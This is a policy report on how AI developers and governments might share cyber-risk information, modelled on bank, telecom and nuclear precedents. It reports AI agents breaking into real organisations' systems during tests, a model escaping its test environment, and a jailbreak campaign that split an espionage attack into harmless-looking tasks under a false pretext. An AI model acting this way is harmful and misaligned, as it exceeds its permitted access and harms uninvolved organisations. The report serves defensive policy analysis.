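# Coordinating AI Developers and Governments on Cyber Risk: Precedents from Finance, Telecommunications and Nuclear Safety

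## What AI developers and governments know about cyber risk, and what each lacks

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can now find flaws in software and break into computer networks with little or no human help, which is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. The developer usually learns how good a new model is at this before anyone else does. Governments know which hostile groups are active, what they are after, and which hospitals or power companies would be easiest to hurt. Banks, telephone companies and nuclear plant operators have long faced versions of the same problem, in which private firms and the state each have only part of what they need to know. The information exchanges, reporting rules and inspection schemes they built to deal with it are the main precedents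 for AI.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a change to the product that removes the flaw, and it protects a computer only once it is installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to patch. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave, such as the internet addresses they connect from.

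A model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to find flaws in computer systems, exploit them and carry out intrusions. Each developer sets its own threshold for when this capability becomes dangerous. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six member companies, most thresholds are variations on two ideas: that a model gives a lot of help to people with little expertise, or that it runs a whole attack without a human. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" if it can, unaided, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. Amazon instead asks whether a model gives "material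 uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker. The Forum concedes that words like "significant" leave much to each firm's judgement, so an official who hears from two developers cannot assume that they are using the same scale.

Attackers and defenders can use the same capability because their work starts the same way, with a person or a model finding a mistake in a program. The attacker then writes an exploit, while the program's maker writes a patch. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, whereas a defender has to test the patch, send it out and wait for every owner to install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon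 expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

### Capabilities and attacks in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, builds simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, for models to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December these two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. Both solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

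GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the conditions favored the model, because AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that runs security tests on AI models, reports a second set of tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

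Real attackers are getting results with much less. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use software, built for authorised security testing, that lets a model work through an intrusion by itself. They pair it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. That same week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks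 involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

The autumn's attacks show what weaker models can do against old flaws, and are not evidence that criminals have anything like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. But criminals may not be limited to weaker models for long. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them outside the developer's control, trail the frontier by four to eight months. If that lag applies to hacking too, anyone with enough hardware could have a model able to solve Zero Energy by some time in 2027.

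### Four kinds of information

Developers could share at least four kinds of information: how capable a model is, which vulnerabilities it has found, how customers misuse it, and which incidents the model itself has caused. Under an agreement of March 2025, *FMF Information-Sharing*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", with no separate category for incidents caused by models. "Vulnerabilities" there means weaknesses in the AI models, such as ways round their safeguards, not flaws that a model finds in other people's software.

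The developer is the first to learn what a model can do, sometimes by a wide margin. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before and promised that government testing would follow. Governments need this information to warn operators of essential services, and software makers need it to write patches. It goes out of date within months. A later version of Mythos Preview solved a cyber range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the AI Security Institute observed that capability can jump without a new release.

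Experts disagree about how predictable these jumps are. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that the latest models followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). AISI's experience suggests otherwise. It measures the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that rate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In December AISI admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A trend that forecasters have to keep revising upward gives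 officials little warning, which is a reason for them to want test results directly and early. A leaked score would do little harm, since developers publish many of them anyway, but an attacker could copy the method from a full record of how the model broke in.

Whoever ran the model, whether a developer, a customer or a government, holds the list of vulnerabilities it found. The maker of the flawed product needs that list first, then everyone who uses the product. New Zealand's NCSC says in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos alone found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Leaking a list of unpatched flaws would be worse than leaking any other information about cyber risk, because it shows attackers which systems to target and roughly how. Once a patch exists, the danger falls only as fast as people install it, which can take years on neglected machines. The number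 of flaws is also a problem. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC, said in November that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. In July 2026, the US government launched a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to receive and sort flaws that people find with AI.

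When a customer uses a model for a cyberattack, the developer can see what the account asked the model to do, but often not who is behind the account or whether the attack worked. The victim and the police see signs of the attack on the victim's systems, such as strange traffic, new accounts and missing files. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of their operations. Tracing such a group requires combining the developer's evidence with what the victim and the police have found.

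Developers and governments have little time to combine what they know. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) (a presidential order requires the name "Super Intelligence" for AI) lists internet addresses that attackers have used, but warns that a cloud company may since have given any of them to a harmless customer. Attackers can also change the labels their tools use to identify themselves. Knowledge of an attacker's habits stays useful for longer. If misuse reports leaked, attackers would learn that someone had noticed them, and the leak might expose innocent customers' private conversations. With open-weight models, the developer may have no evidence to contribute, since the attacker runs the model on private machines and no developer keeps a log. The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks suggests that this is already common.

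**Incidents caused by models.** In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was responsible. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had been running on its models in a security test with reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test sessions and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to CTV News' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test* reported that two of the three had been unaware of the intrusions and the third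 could not be reached.

When a model gets into another company's systems during a test, its developer may be the only party able to find out what happened, and it may not look until a rival discloses a similar incident. The victim needs to know within hours, while the lesson stays useful to other developers for much longer. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, and Google confirmed this only months later, according to a news report that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog. Irregular ran that test and was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A prompt report of the May incident might have led the other developers to check their own tests weeks sooner.

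Nuclear engineers use the term precursor event for a minor failure or near miss that shows how a serious accident could happen. OpenAI had some of these too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's own review, that OpenAI missed internal warning signs weeks before the breach. If the technical holes have been closed, a leak of records about such events would mostly hurt the developer, through lawsuits and embarrassment. Developers can therefore share these records more safely than a list of unpatched flaws, though they are probably no more willing to do so.

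### What each side has that the other needs

Governments have classified intelligence. A developer may notice that an account behaves like a professional attacker, while an intelligence service may know which foreign ministry employs the person behind it. Governments also have legal powers that no company has, including the power to demand records, seize servers and make arrests. They deal regularly with the operators of water systems, electricity grids and hospitals, whereas a developer whose model finds a flaw in pump control software may not know which towns use it.

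Governments lack early access to AI models and people who understand them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* notes that technical AI experts are few and that almost all of them work in the private sector. Developers have those experts, along with the unreleased models, test results and customer logs.

Some channels between developers and governments already exist. Many developers have voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, and Executive Order 14409 provides for government testing of the models with the strongest cyber capability. Meserole wants policymakers to build on existing channels rather than create new ones, which is unsurprising because he speaks for the firms that set up one of them. But he also described policymakers' awareness of where cyber capabilities were heading as relatively low, which suggests that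 the existing channels don't work well. Legal uncertainty may be part of the problem. He asked for clearer guidance on what rival firms may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a firm had volunteered to an agency.

### Why finance, telecommunications and nuclear power

Of the many industries that share information with governments, finance, telecommunications and nuclear power resemble AI in a combination of three ways. Their firms compete, or at least have different owners, and have commercial reasons to withhold information. One firm's failure can also hurt the rest. A bank that cannot pay leaves other banks short, and an intruder in one telephone network may get into the networks connected to it. Nuclear plants are less physically connected, but an accident at one can turn the public and the regulator against all of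 them. Finally, governments cannot simply let such firms fail, because they pay pensions through banks, run emergency services over commercial networks and need the electricity that nuclear plants generate.

AI developers are already partly in the same position. Test incidents over the summer raised doubts about the whole industry's precautions, and governments increasingly want to use developers' models for defence. Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mastercard and Visa, signed an open letter in August 2026 calling for a joint effort on cyber defence. Telling a competitor about a failed safeguard is much harder than signing such a letter.

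The comparison with finance could fail because of the number of companies involved. Finance has thousands of firms, and its Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member organisation for exchanging threat intelligence, can pass on a warning without naming the bank it came from. The Frontier Model Forum has six members. A group that small can meet easily, but if one company reports a problem anonymously, the other five could probably guess which one it was.

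AI models also change faster than reactors. An inspection cycle or reporting deadline that suits a reactor, whose design stays much the same for decades, may be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months.

Probably the most important difference is that the AI developer's own product is the hazard. A developer that reports a dangerous capability in what it sells may face a delayed release or restrictions, whereas a bank that reports a break-in is describing an outsider's crime. Nuclear operators face a conflict like the developer's, since the danger in their industry also comes from their own plants. But unlike a reactor, which stays where it was built, a model is a file, and nobody can recall it after a thief has copied it or its developer has published it.

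## Exchanges run by the firms themselves in finance

Finance was the first American industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The government asked for it, but the firms designed it, paid for it and decided what officials would see. AI developers have since set up a member-run exchange, with far fewer members and a much shorter record.

### From a presidential directive to FS-ISAC

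In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63) on protecting the systems behind banking, telecommunications, electricity, water and other essential services. Companies owned most of these systems, and Clinton wanted to regulate them only if the market materially failed. He gave each sector a lead agency (the Treasury for banking) and told officials to "strongly encourage" companies to create an information sharing and analysis center. The companies would design the center and decide how it dealt with the government. Clinton suggested that they borrow from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The center would employ technical experts, collect statistics and look for patterns, but have no power to regulate or prosecute.

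PDD-63 describes a single center for all industries, but the sectors built their own. Financial firms opened theirs, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), on 1 October 1999 at the Treasury's request. Its members own and run it as a nonprofit. By 2018 a national council of such centers had 24 members, according to Senate testimony by Bill Nelson (2018), then FS-ISAC's chief executive.

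The big banks were slow to join. Ty Sagalow (2002), an insurance executive on the FS-ISAC board, told the Senate in May 2002 that FS-ISAC had just over 50 members, including only five of the ten largest commercial banks. He blamed company lawyers, who worried that competitors could obtain reports through freedom of information requests, that talking to rivals might break antitrust law, and that someone would sue over what a report revealed. Their advice, as he put it, was "Better to keep your mouth shut." Congress has since passed laws that address much of what worried them.

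Sharing also depended on trust. The GAO, Congress's auditors, studied organisations that already shared information successfully, and all of them said that trust was essential and grew only over time, through personal relationships. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2001) reported that getting new members to start sharing was one of their hardest problems. In FS-ISAC's early days, members submitted a report about once every six months. The Treasury could have tried to speed up sharing with grants, tax incentives or regulation, but GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003) found that it had not comprehensively assessed whether any of them would help.

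### How a report travels

Suppose a bank's staff find that someone has broken into a payments server. They log on to FS-ISAC's web portal and describe how they noticed the attack, which internet addresses it came from and how they responded. Conry Murray (2011) explains in *How Wall Street Works With The Feds* that they can name the bank or stay anonymous. They can send the report to every member or only to certain groups, and they decide whether government agencies may receive it. FS-ISAC promises never to attribute data to a member without that member's permission.

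FS-ISAC's analysts and a committee of members help work out what has happened. In autumn 2010, when a worm was spreading through a zero-day vulnerability, committee members compared observations over a couple of days and worked out where it came from and what it did, while antivirus companies were learning about it too. After an analysis, members receive an alert with a description of the threat, its severity and recommended solutions.

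Senders also give alerts a color under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it, such as the people on a call. Recipients may pass amber information to colleagues and clients who need it, though a stricter version of amber excludes clients. Green information can go to the wider security community but not to the public. Anyone may publish information labeled clear (formerly white). The labels have no legal force of their own, so they work only if members respect them. A 2019 conference program, IQPC's *Agenda Day 2*, lists the protocol and anonymous submission among the foundations of the trust that FS-ISAC built after a poor start.

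FS-ISAC sends alerts by email, portal, telephone and automated feed. In an emergency it holds a conference call, and Nelson said more than 3,000 people had joined the latest one.

With the sender's permission, a report also goes to the Treasury, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Dan DeWaal, security chief at Options Clearing Corporation, a founding member, told Conry Murray that most reports were anonymous, and that his firm generally let the government see the ones it submitted anonymously. Anonymity therefore probably increased the number of reports officials received, but it also made them less useful, since an investigator may want to ask the victim questions.

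The government also shared information with banks. In late 2009 the FBI asked for help with criminal gangs in Eastern Europe that were attacking commercial bank accounts. It supplied intelligence, and FS-ISAC turned this into advice that trade associations sent to banks across the country.

When members decide what the government sees, the government can miss early warnings. In May 2000 a financial exchange learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did and did not directly alert the relevant agencies, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). The virus went on to reach an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. FS-ISAC still considers its independence critical to its success, on the grounds that members got much of the benefit from one another rather than from governments.

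### The attacks on US banks in 2012 and 2013

In September 2012 attackers began to flood the websites of Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and other US banks with so much traffic that customers could not log in. Such denial-of-service attacks block access but steal nothing. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who had worked for companies acting on behalf of the Iranian government. The prosecutors counted 46 targets, most of them financial, and at least 176 days of attacks between late 2011 and mid-2013.

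On 19 September, within about a day of the first trouble at Bank of America, FS-ISAC raised its threat level for the whole sector from "elevated" to "high". The attackers moved from bank to bank and often announced their targets beforehand, so what one bank learned about the traffic and how to filter it could help the next. Members also had little reason to hide an attack, because anyone could see whose website was down.

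The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security contributed lists of the internet addresses sending the attack traffic. They were slower to tell banks who the attackers were, which was classified. Reuters reported in May 2013 that the FBI had given bank security officers and executives one-day clearances and briefed them by video link in more than 40 field offices. By then the banks had been under attack for more than half a year. In January 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that banks were also pressing the government to block the attacks or stop them at their source, which no exchange could do for them.

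The episode shows that competing banks can quickly help each other against a common attacker when the attack is visible and no bank is to blame. It is much weaker evidence that firms will report their own mistakes, as AI developers would have to do after an incident like those of summer 2026.

### Why the largest banks formed a smaller group

FS-ISAC grew quickly after the attacks. In November 2014 a council of federal bank regulators recommended that institutions of every size join, and more than 4,500 community banks and credit unions did so between 2014 and 2018. Nelson told CU Times (2016) that membership had passed 7,000. An exchange of that size is good for spreading warnings but poorly suited to discussing how someone might bring down the payment system.

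In 2016 the chief executives of eight firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC) as a subsidiary of FS-ISAC. The government had designated all eight firms as critical infrastructure. Eight more institutions soon joined, including companies that clear and settle trades for the rest of the industry.

According to Nelson, FSARC's members identify the processes and technologies that the whole financial system depends on, and write plans to keep them running. They work with Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the military to get early warning of attacks on those systems, and with the police to disrupt the most sophisticated attackers.

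The nature of the work probably explains much of the group's small size. A list of the points where one failure would spread through the financial system would be very useful to an attacker, and the risk of a leak rises with every recipient. Intelligence agencies can also grant security clearances to a few dozen people at 16 firms much more easily than to staff at 7,000. In a group of 16, people get to know each other, which the GAO's interviewees had considered essential, and everyone notices a firm that never contributes. Nelson did not say that the big banks distrusted the other members, or that the 2012 attacks had prompted them to form the group.

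FS-ISAC had already been moving in this direction. It runs "circles of trust" for particular jobs and kinds of institution, and holds a monthly confidential meeting for security chiefs at firms in certain membership tiers. FSARC took the same idea further without replacing the larger exchange. Small banks still get alerts from FS-ISAC, and the firms whose failure would hurt everyone can discuss their worst problems in FSARC.

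### Who contributes and who only reads

Free riding, or benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it, is hard to measure in FS-ISAC because most available numbers count people who receive information. Nearly 20,000 people attended its webinars in the year before Nelson's testimony. Attendance at monthly unclassified briefings with the Treasury rose from 200 to 2,000, according to FS-ISAC. Nelson did report that discussion and participation among community institutions grew by 24% in 2017, but he gave no starting figure and did not separate people who supplied intelligence from those who asked questions about it.

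The 2015 US State of Cybercrime Survey gives a rough idea of how common sharing was across the economy. About 25% of the just over 500 executives and officials surveyed took part in any sharing of cyber information, the same as a year earlier. Banking and finance were among the sectors most likely to share, according to Bitdefender's *Cybersecurity Intelligence Sharing Unpopular Among Most Enterprises*.

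A credit union that reads other members' warnings but submits none does little harm. Using a warning does not make it less useful to others, and the credit union may have few attacks worth reporting. Free riding matters more when a large bank, which sees many attacks, withholds its reports in the hope that another bank will report first. The number of members that submit reports is therefore less important than whether those that see many attacks are among them.

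FS-ISAC tried to make contributing easier and less risky by offering anonymity, color labels and control over who receives a report. Some firms made contributing routine. Options Clearing Corporation, for example, made submissions to FS-ISAC a regular part of its incident response plan, so nobody had to argue for one during a crisis.

Around 2014, FS-ISAC was also developing software to pass indicators of an attack, such as suspicious internet addresses, directly between members' computers. Early testing collected 6 million indicators, according to Banking Exchange. These came from open sources rather than from members, so the figure does not show whether banks were sharing more. Software can spread a report in seconds once somebody has decided to send it. It helps less when a bank's lawyers have forbidden sharing, and it can overwhelm analysts with indicators of little value.

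### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers have started with a small group, the Frontier Model Forum, and have no larger one around it. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their March 2025 agreement covers flaws in the models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological and chemical weapons.

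The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, describes the rules. A company may use the information for purposes such as improving its threat detection, safeguards, safety tests or incident plans, but it may not use a rival's disclosure to build a better commercial product. Such a rule is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a rival's method works can't forget it when choosing what to try next.

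According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. They have also used the agreement to write guidance on handling requests that could serve either research or an attack. By May the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

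It did not give the number of exchanges, their duration or an example of an attack that an exchange had stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of implementation and use as unclear, and the later updates clarify only part of this. An outsider cannot tell whether the six companies exchange reports every day or twice a year, as the banks did at first.

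The test incidents of 2026 are not encouraging. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that near misses and other precursor events should generally be shared through voluntary channels rather than compulsory reports. Gemini's test intrusions happened that month, yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents only in July. Google may not have known about the intrusions in May, or it may have warned the others privately. But if a warning did go through the Forum's channel, it didn't prompt the kind of review Anthropic carried out after OpenAI's public disclosure.

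The government has no role in the agreement so far. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might share with government partners, whereas FS-ISAC passed reports to several agencies whenever the sender agreed. Individual developers do talk to the government, but officials then have to piece together the companies' separate reports.

### A national AI-ISAC, or the centers that already exist

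In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to share threat information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new malware or flaws in AI models.

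Seven months later the center was still in development. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters in February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" was circulating within the government and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the center so that the industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later, though the Forum's members had already had their own group for almost a year.

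The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since, and the White House has turned to other bodies. It launched Gold Eagle in July. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

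CISA had no visible part in the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. In 1998 the banks had one lead agency, the Treasury, which asked them to set up an exchange and then kept in touch with it. AI developers deal with several agencies whose responsibilities overlap. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. This would give developers a single contact, provided that the White House wanted CISA in that role.

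The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, thinks a new center is unnecessary. Its response to the Action Plan, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats and share intelligence with each other. They also know their own sectors, so they can explain what a threat means for a hospital or a power company. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

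An existing center has an interest in saying this, but the argument is convincing for attacks by criminals and spies. A water company needs to know what an intruder is doing to its network, and it hardly matters whether a person or a model chose the commands. The argument is weaker for things that only developers know, such as what an unreleased model can do, how customers got around safeguards, or what a model did when it escaped from a test. A sector ISAC cannot learn these things by watching its members' networks. A developer has to decide to report them, and would probably rather report them first to a few people who understand the technology.

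The Forum and the existing ISACs could therefore divide the work roughly as FSARC and FS-ISAC do. Developers would discuss models among themselves and pass anything defenders could use to the ISACs. This would need an agreed channel and someone responsible for using it, but not necessarily another membership organisation.

### What a useful alert would contain

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Anthropic's Claude model into doing 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people supervising, and Anthropic's own monitoring caught them, as CNAS recounts. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

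Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. It closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and published its report about two months later. The public version was a valuable warning that such attacks were possible, but it contained no internet addresses or other technical traces that defenders could search for. A hospital's security team can do very little with the knowledge that a model carried out most of the attack.

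An alert modeled on FS-ISAC's would add a severity rating and recommended actions, and would share different parts of the evidence with different recipients. The table shows one way to divide the evidence, with a color for each part.

| Part of the alert | Main recipients | What they could do with it | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the targeted organisations | Each target separately, and the FBI | Check for an intrusion and preserve evidence | Red |
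| Account, payment and connection details | Other developers and investigators | Look for the same customers on other services | Red or strict amber |
| The false story and the sequence of requests | Other developers | Test safeguards and watch for the same pattern | Amber |
| Internet addresses, tools and commands used | Sector ISACs and CISA | Search network logs and block traffic | Amber or green |
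| General method and recommended defenses | Everyone | Fix the weaknesses that the attackers relied on | Clear |

The information in the first two rows is the most urgent, since attackers can change their accounts and addresses within days. It is also the most sensitive, because it can identify victims and innocent customers. Investigators may want to keep some details secret for a time so that attackers do not learn how much anyone knows.

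The Forum's agreement would cover much of what other developers need, since using a false story to get a model to attack someone is a way around the model's safeguards. But the Forum's channel does not reach most of the organisations that a campaign like this might target. Security teams at those organisations already receive alerts from sector ISACs, which is another reason to connect the Forum to the ISACs.

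### Fierce rivals, and developers outside the group

Banks don't compete mainly on the details of their defenses, so one bank can warn another about malware without revealing much of commercial value. When an AI developer reports a dangerous capability, however, it may reveal how far its research has progressed. If it reports a jailbreak, competitors learn where its product is weak, and some of them are trying to win the same government and corporate customers. Making reports anonymous helps little because there are so few developers.

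Having so few members has some advantages. Six companies can agree on a form and a deadline in one meeting, and each can see whether the others contribute. The Forum could also use a trusted outsider to combine reports before anyone else sees them, so members learn that several models share a weakness without learning whose failed first. This would work for common jailbreaks, but it would not hide the source of a report about a capability that only one company is likely to have.

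Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are already planning a smaller group. They hope to launch an AI safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its purpose is to set standards, so it need not compete with the Forum's exchange. But if these three leading developers began to keep their most sensitive warnings to themselves, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would lose them. The largest banks created FSARC inside an exchange that continued to serve everyone else, whereas AI has no larger exchange to pass on any warnings that got out of the smaller group.

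Several important developers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese ones. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans for a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. A company like xAI could join without much difficulty if it wanted to and the six agreed. It would be much harder to include the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open-weight models.

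While a bank that ignores FS-ISAC mostly endangers itself and the firms it deals with, a developer that publishes a capable open-weight model endangers everyone, because attackers can download it too. Meserole told Congress that adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, makes this worse. The new model acquires the capabilities without the safeguards. He thought efforts to secure US infrastructure would fail unless the government also dealt with distillation.

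Developers can help each other detect some attempts to copy their models. Someone who wants to copy several models may spread the requests over many accounts and companies, so that each developer sees only a fragment. CNAS wants the law to protect firms that share signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of queries. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a determined copier can still buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which are much harder to police.

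Sharing among the six can also give outsiders time to prepare. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months, a prompt report that a new model can break into well-defended networks gives banks, hospitals and software makers about that long before anyone can download something similar. Giving such warnings is probably the most useful thing the group can do about developers who will never join it. But the warnings help only if they leave the group, and the Forum has not yet set up a regular way to pass them to governments or the sector ISACs.

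Bringing Chinese developers into the exchange itself looks unrealistic for now. US export control law may limit what American companies can tell them, and no American developer will want to send evidence about a Chinese espionage group to a company under the same government's authority. China has also threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain its AI models. FS-ISAC had members in 44 countries by 2018 and believes it benefited from having no formal tie to any one country, but it shared information about criminals whom nearly all its members wanted to stop.

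A narrower exchange about accidents might still be possible. Chinese developers have as much reason as American ones to want to know that a model can escape its test environment and get into someone else's network. A warning that described the faulty setup but not how the model broke in would reveal very little.

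## Joint operations centres in telecommunications

Banks in FS-ISAC decide report by report what the government sees. American telephone companies went further and, from 1984, sent employees to work in a government operations room, where officials could ask them about the networks their companies ran. This helped carriers restore service after disasters, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. It helped much less against Chinese spies who spent years inside the carriers' networks without interrupting calls.

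### From the Cuban missile crisis to the break-up of AT&T

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. Communications inside the US government were also poor, because the military, the diplomats and the intelligence agencies ran separate networks with few connections. The crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also led President John F. Kennedy to create the National Communications System (NCS) in August 1963, to link the agencies' networks and keep them working in an emergency, including a nuclear war.

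The NCS still depended on commercial lines, most of which belonged to AT&T, which ran nearly all long-distance service and most local service. An official who needed a circuit repaired could call one company. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was suing to break up AT&T as a monopoly. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the department to drop the case, arguing that the military relied on a single national network. The department went ahead, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

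President Ronald Reagan responded that September by setting up the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of up to 30 chief executives from telephone, computer, aerospace and other companies. He wanted their advice on how the government could keep its emergency communications once many competing firms ran the network. They recommended a joint operations room, and the National Coordinating Center (NCC) opened on 3 January 1984, two days after the break-up took effect.

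The chief executives on NSTAC met occasionally to advise on policy, while their employees at the NCC handled emergencies. The committee probably also made it easier to staff the center, since a chief executive who had told the president that a joint center was necessary couldn't easily refuse to send anyone to it.

### Inside the National Coordinating Center

The larger carriers each kept a resident representative at the NCC, alongside officials from the Defense Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and other agencies. Residents were useful mainly because they knew their companies. If the Air Force lost a circuit to a radar station, the carrier's resident knew which control room to phone and whether the promised repair time was realistic. Companies without a resident named a contact whom the NCC could reach at any hour, so in either case nobody had to spend the first hours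 of an emergency finding out whom to ask.

Residents held security clearances, so officials could tell them which circuits mattered most and why, or describe a threat that was still secret. But a resident could not repeat secret information to an engineer without a clearance, and the engineer was usually the one who had to act. Officials therefore still had to write a version that included what to do but left out how they knew.

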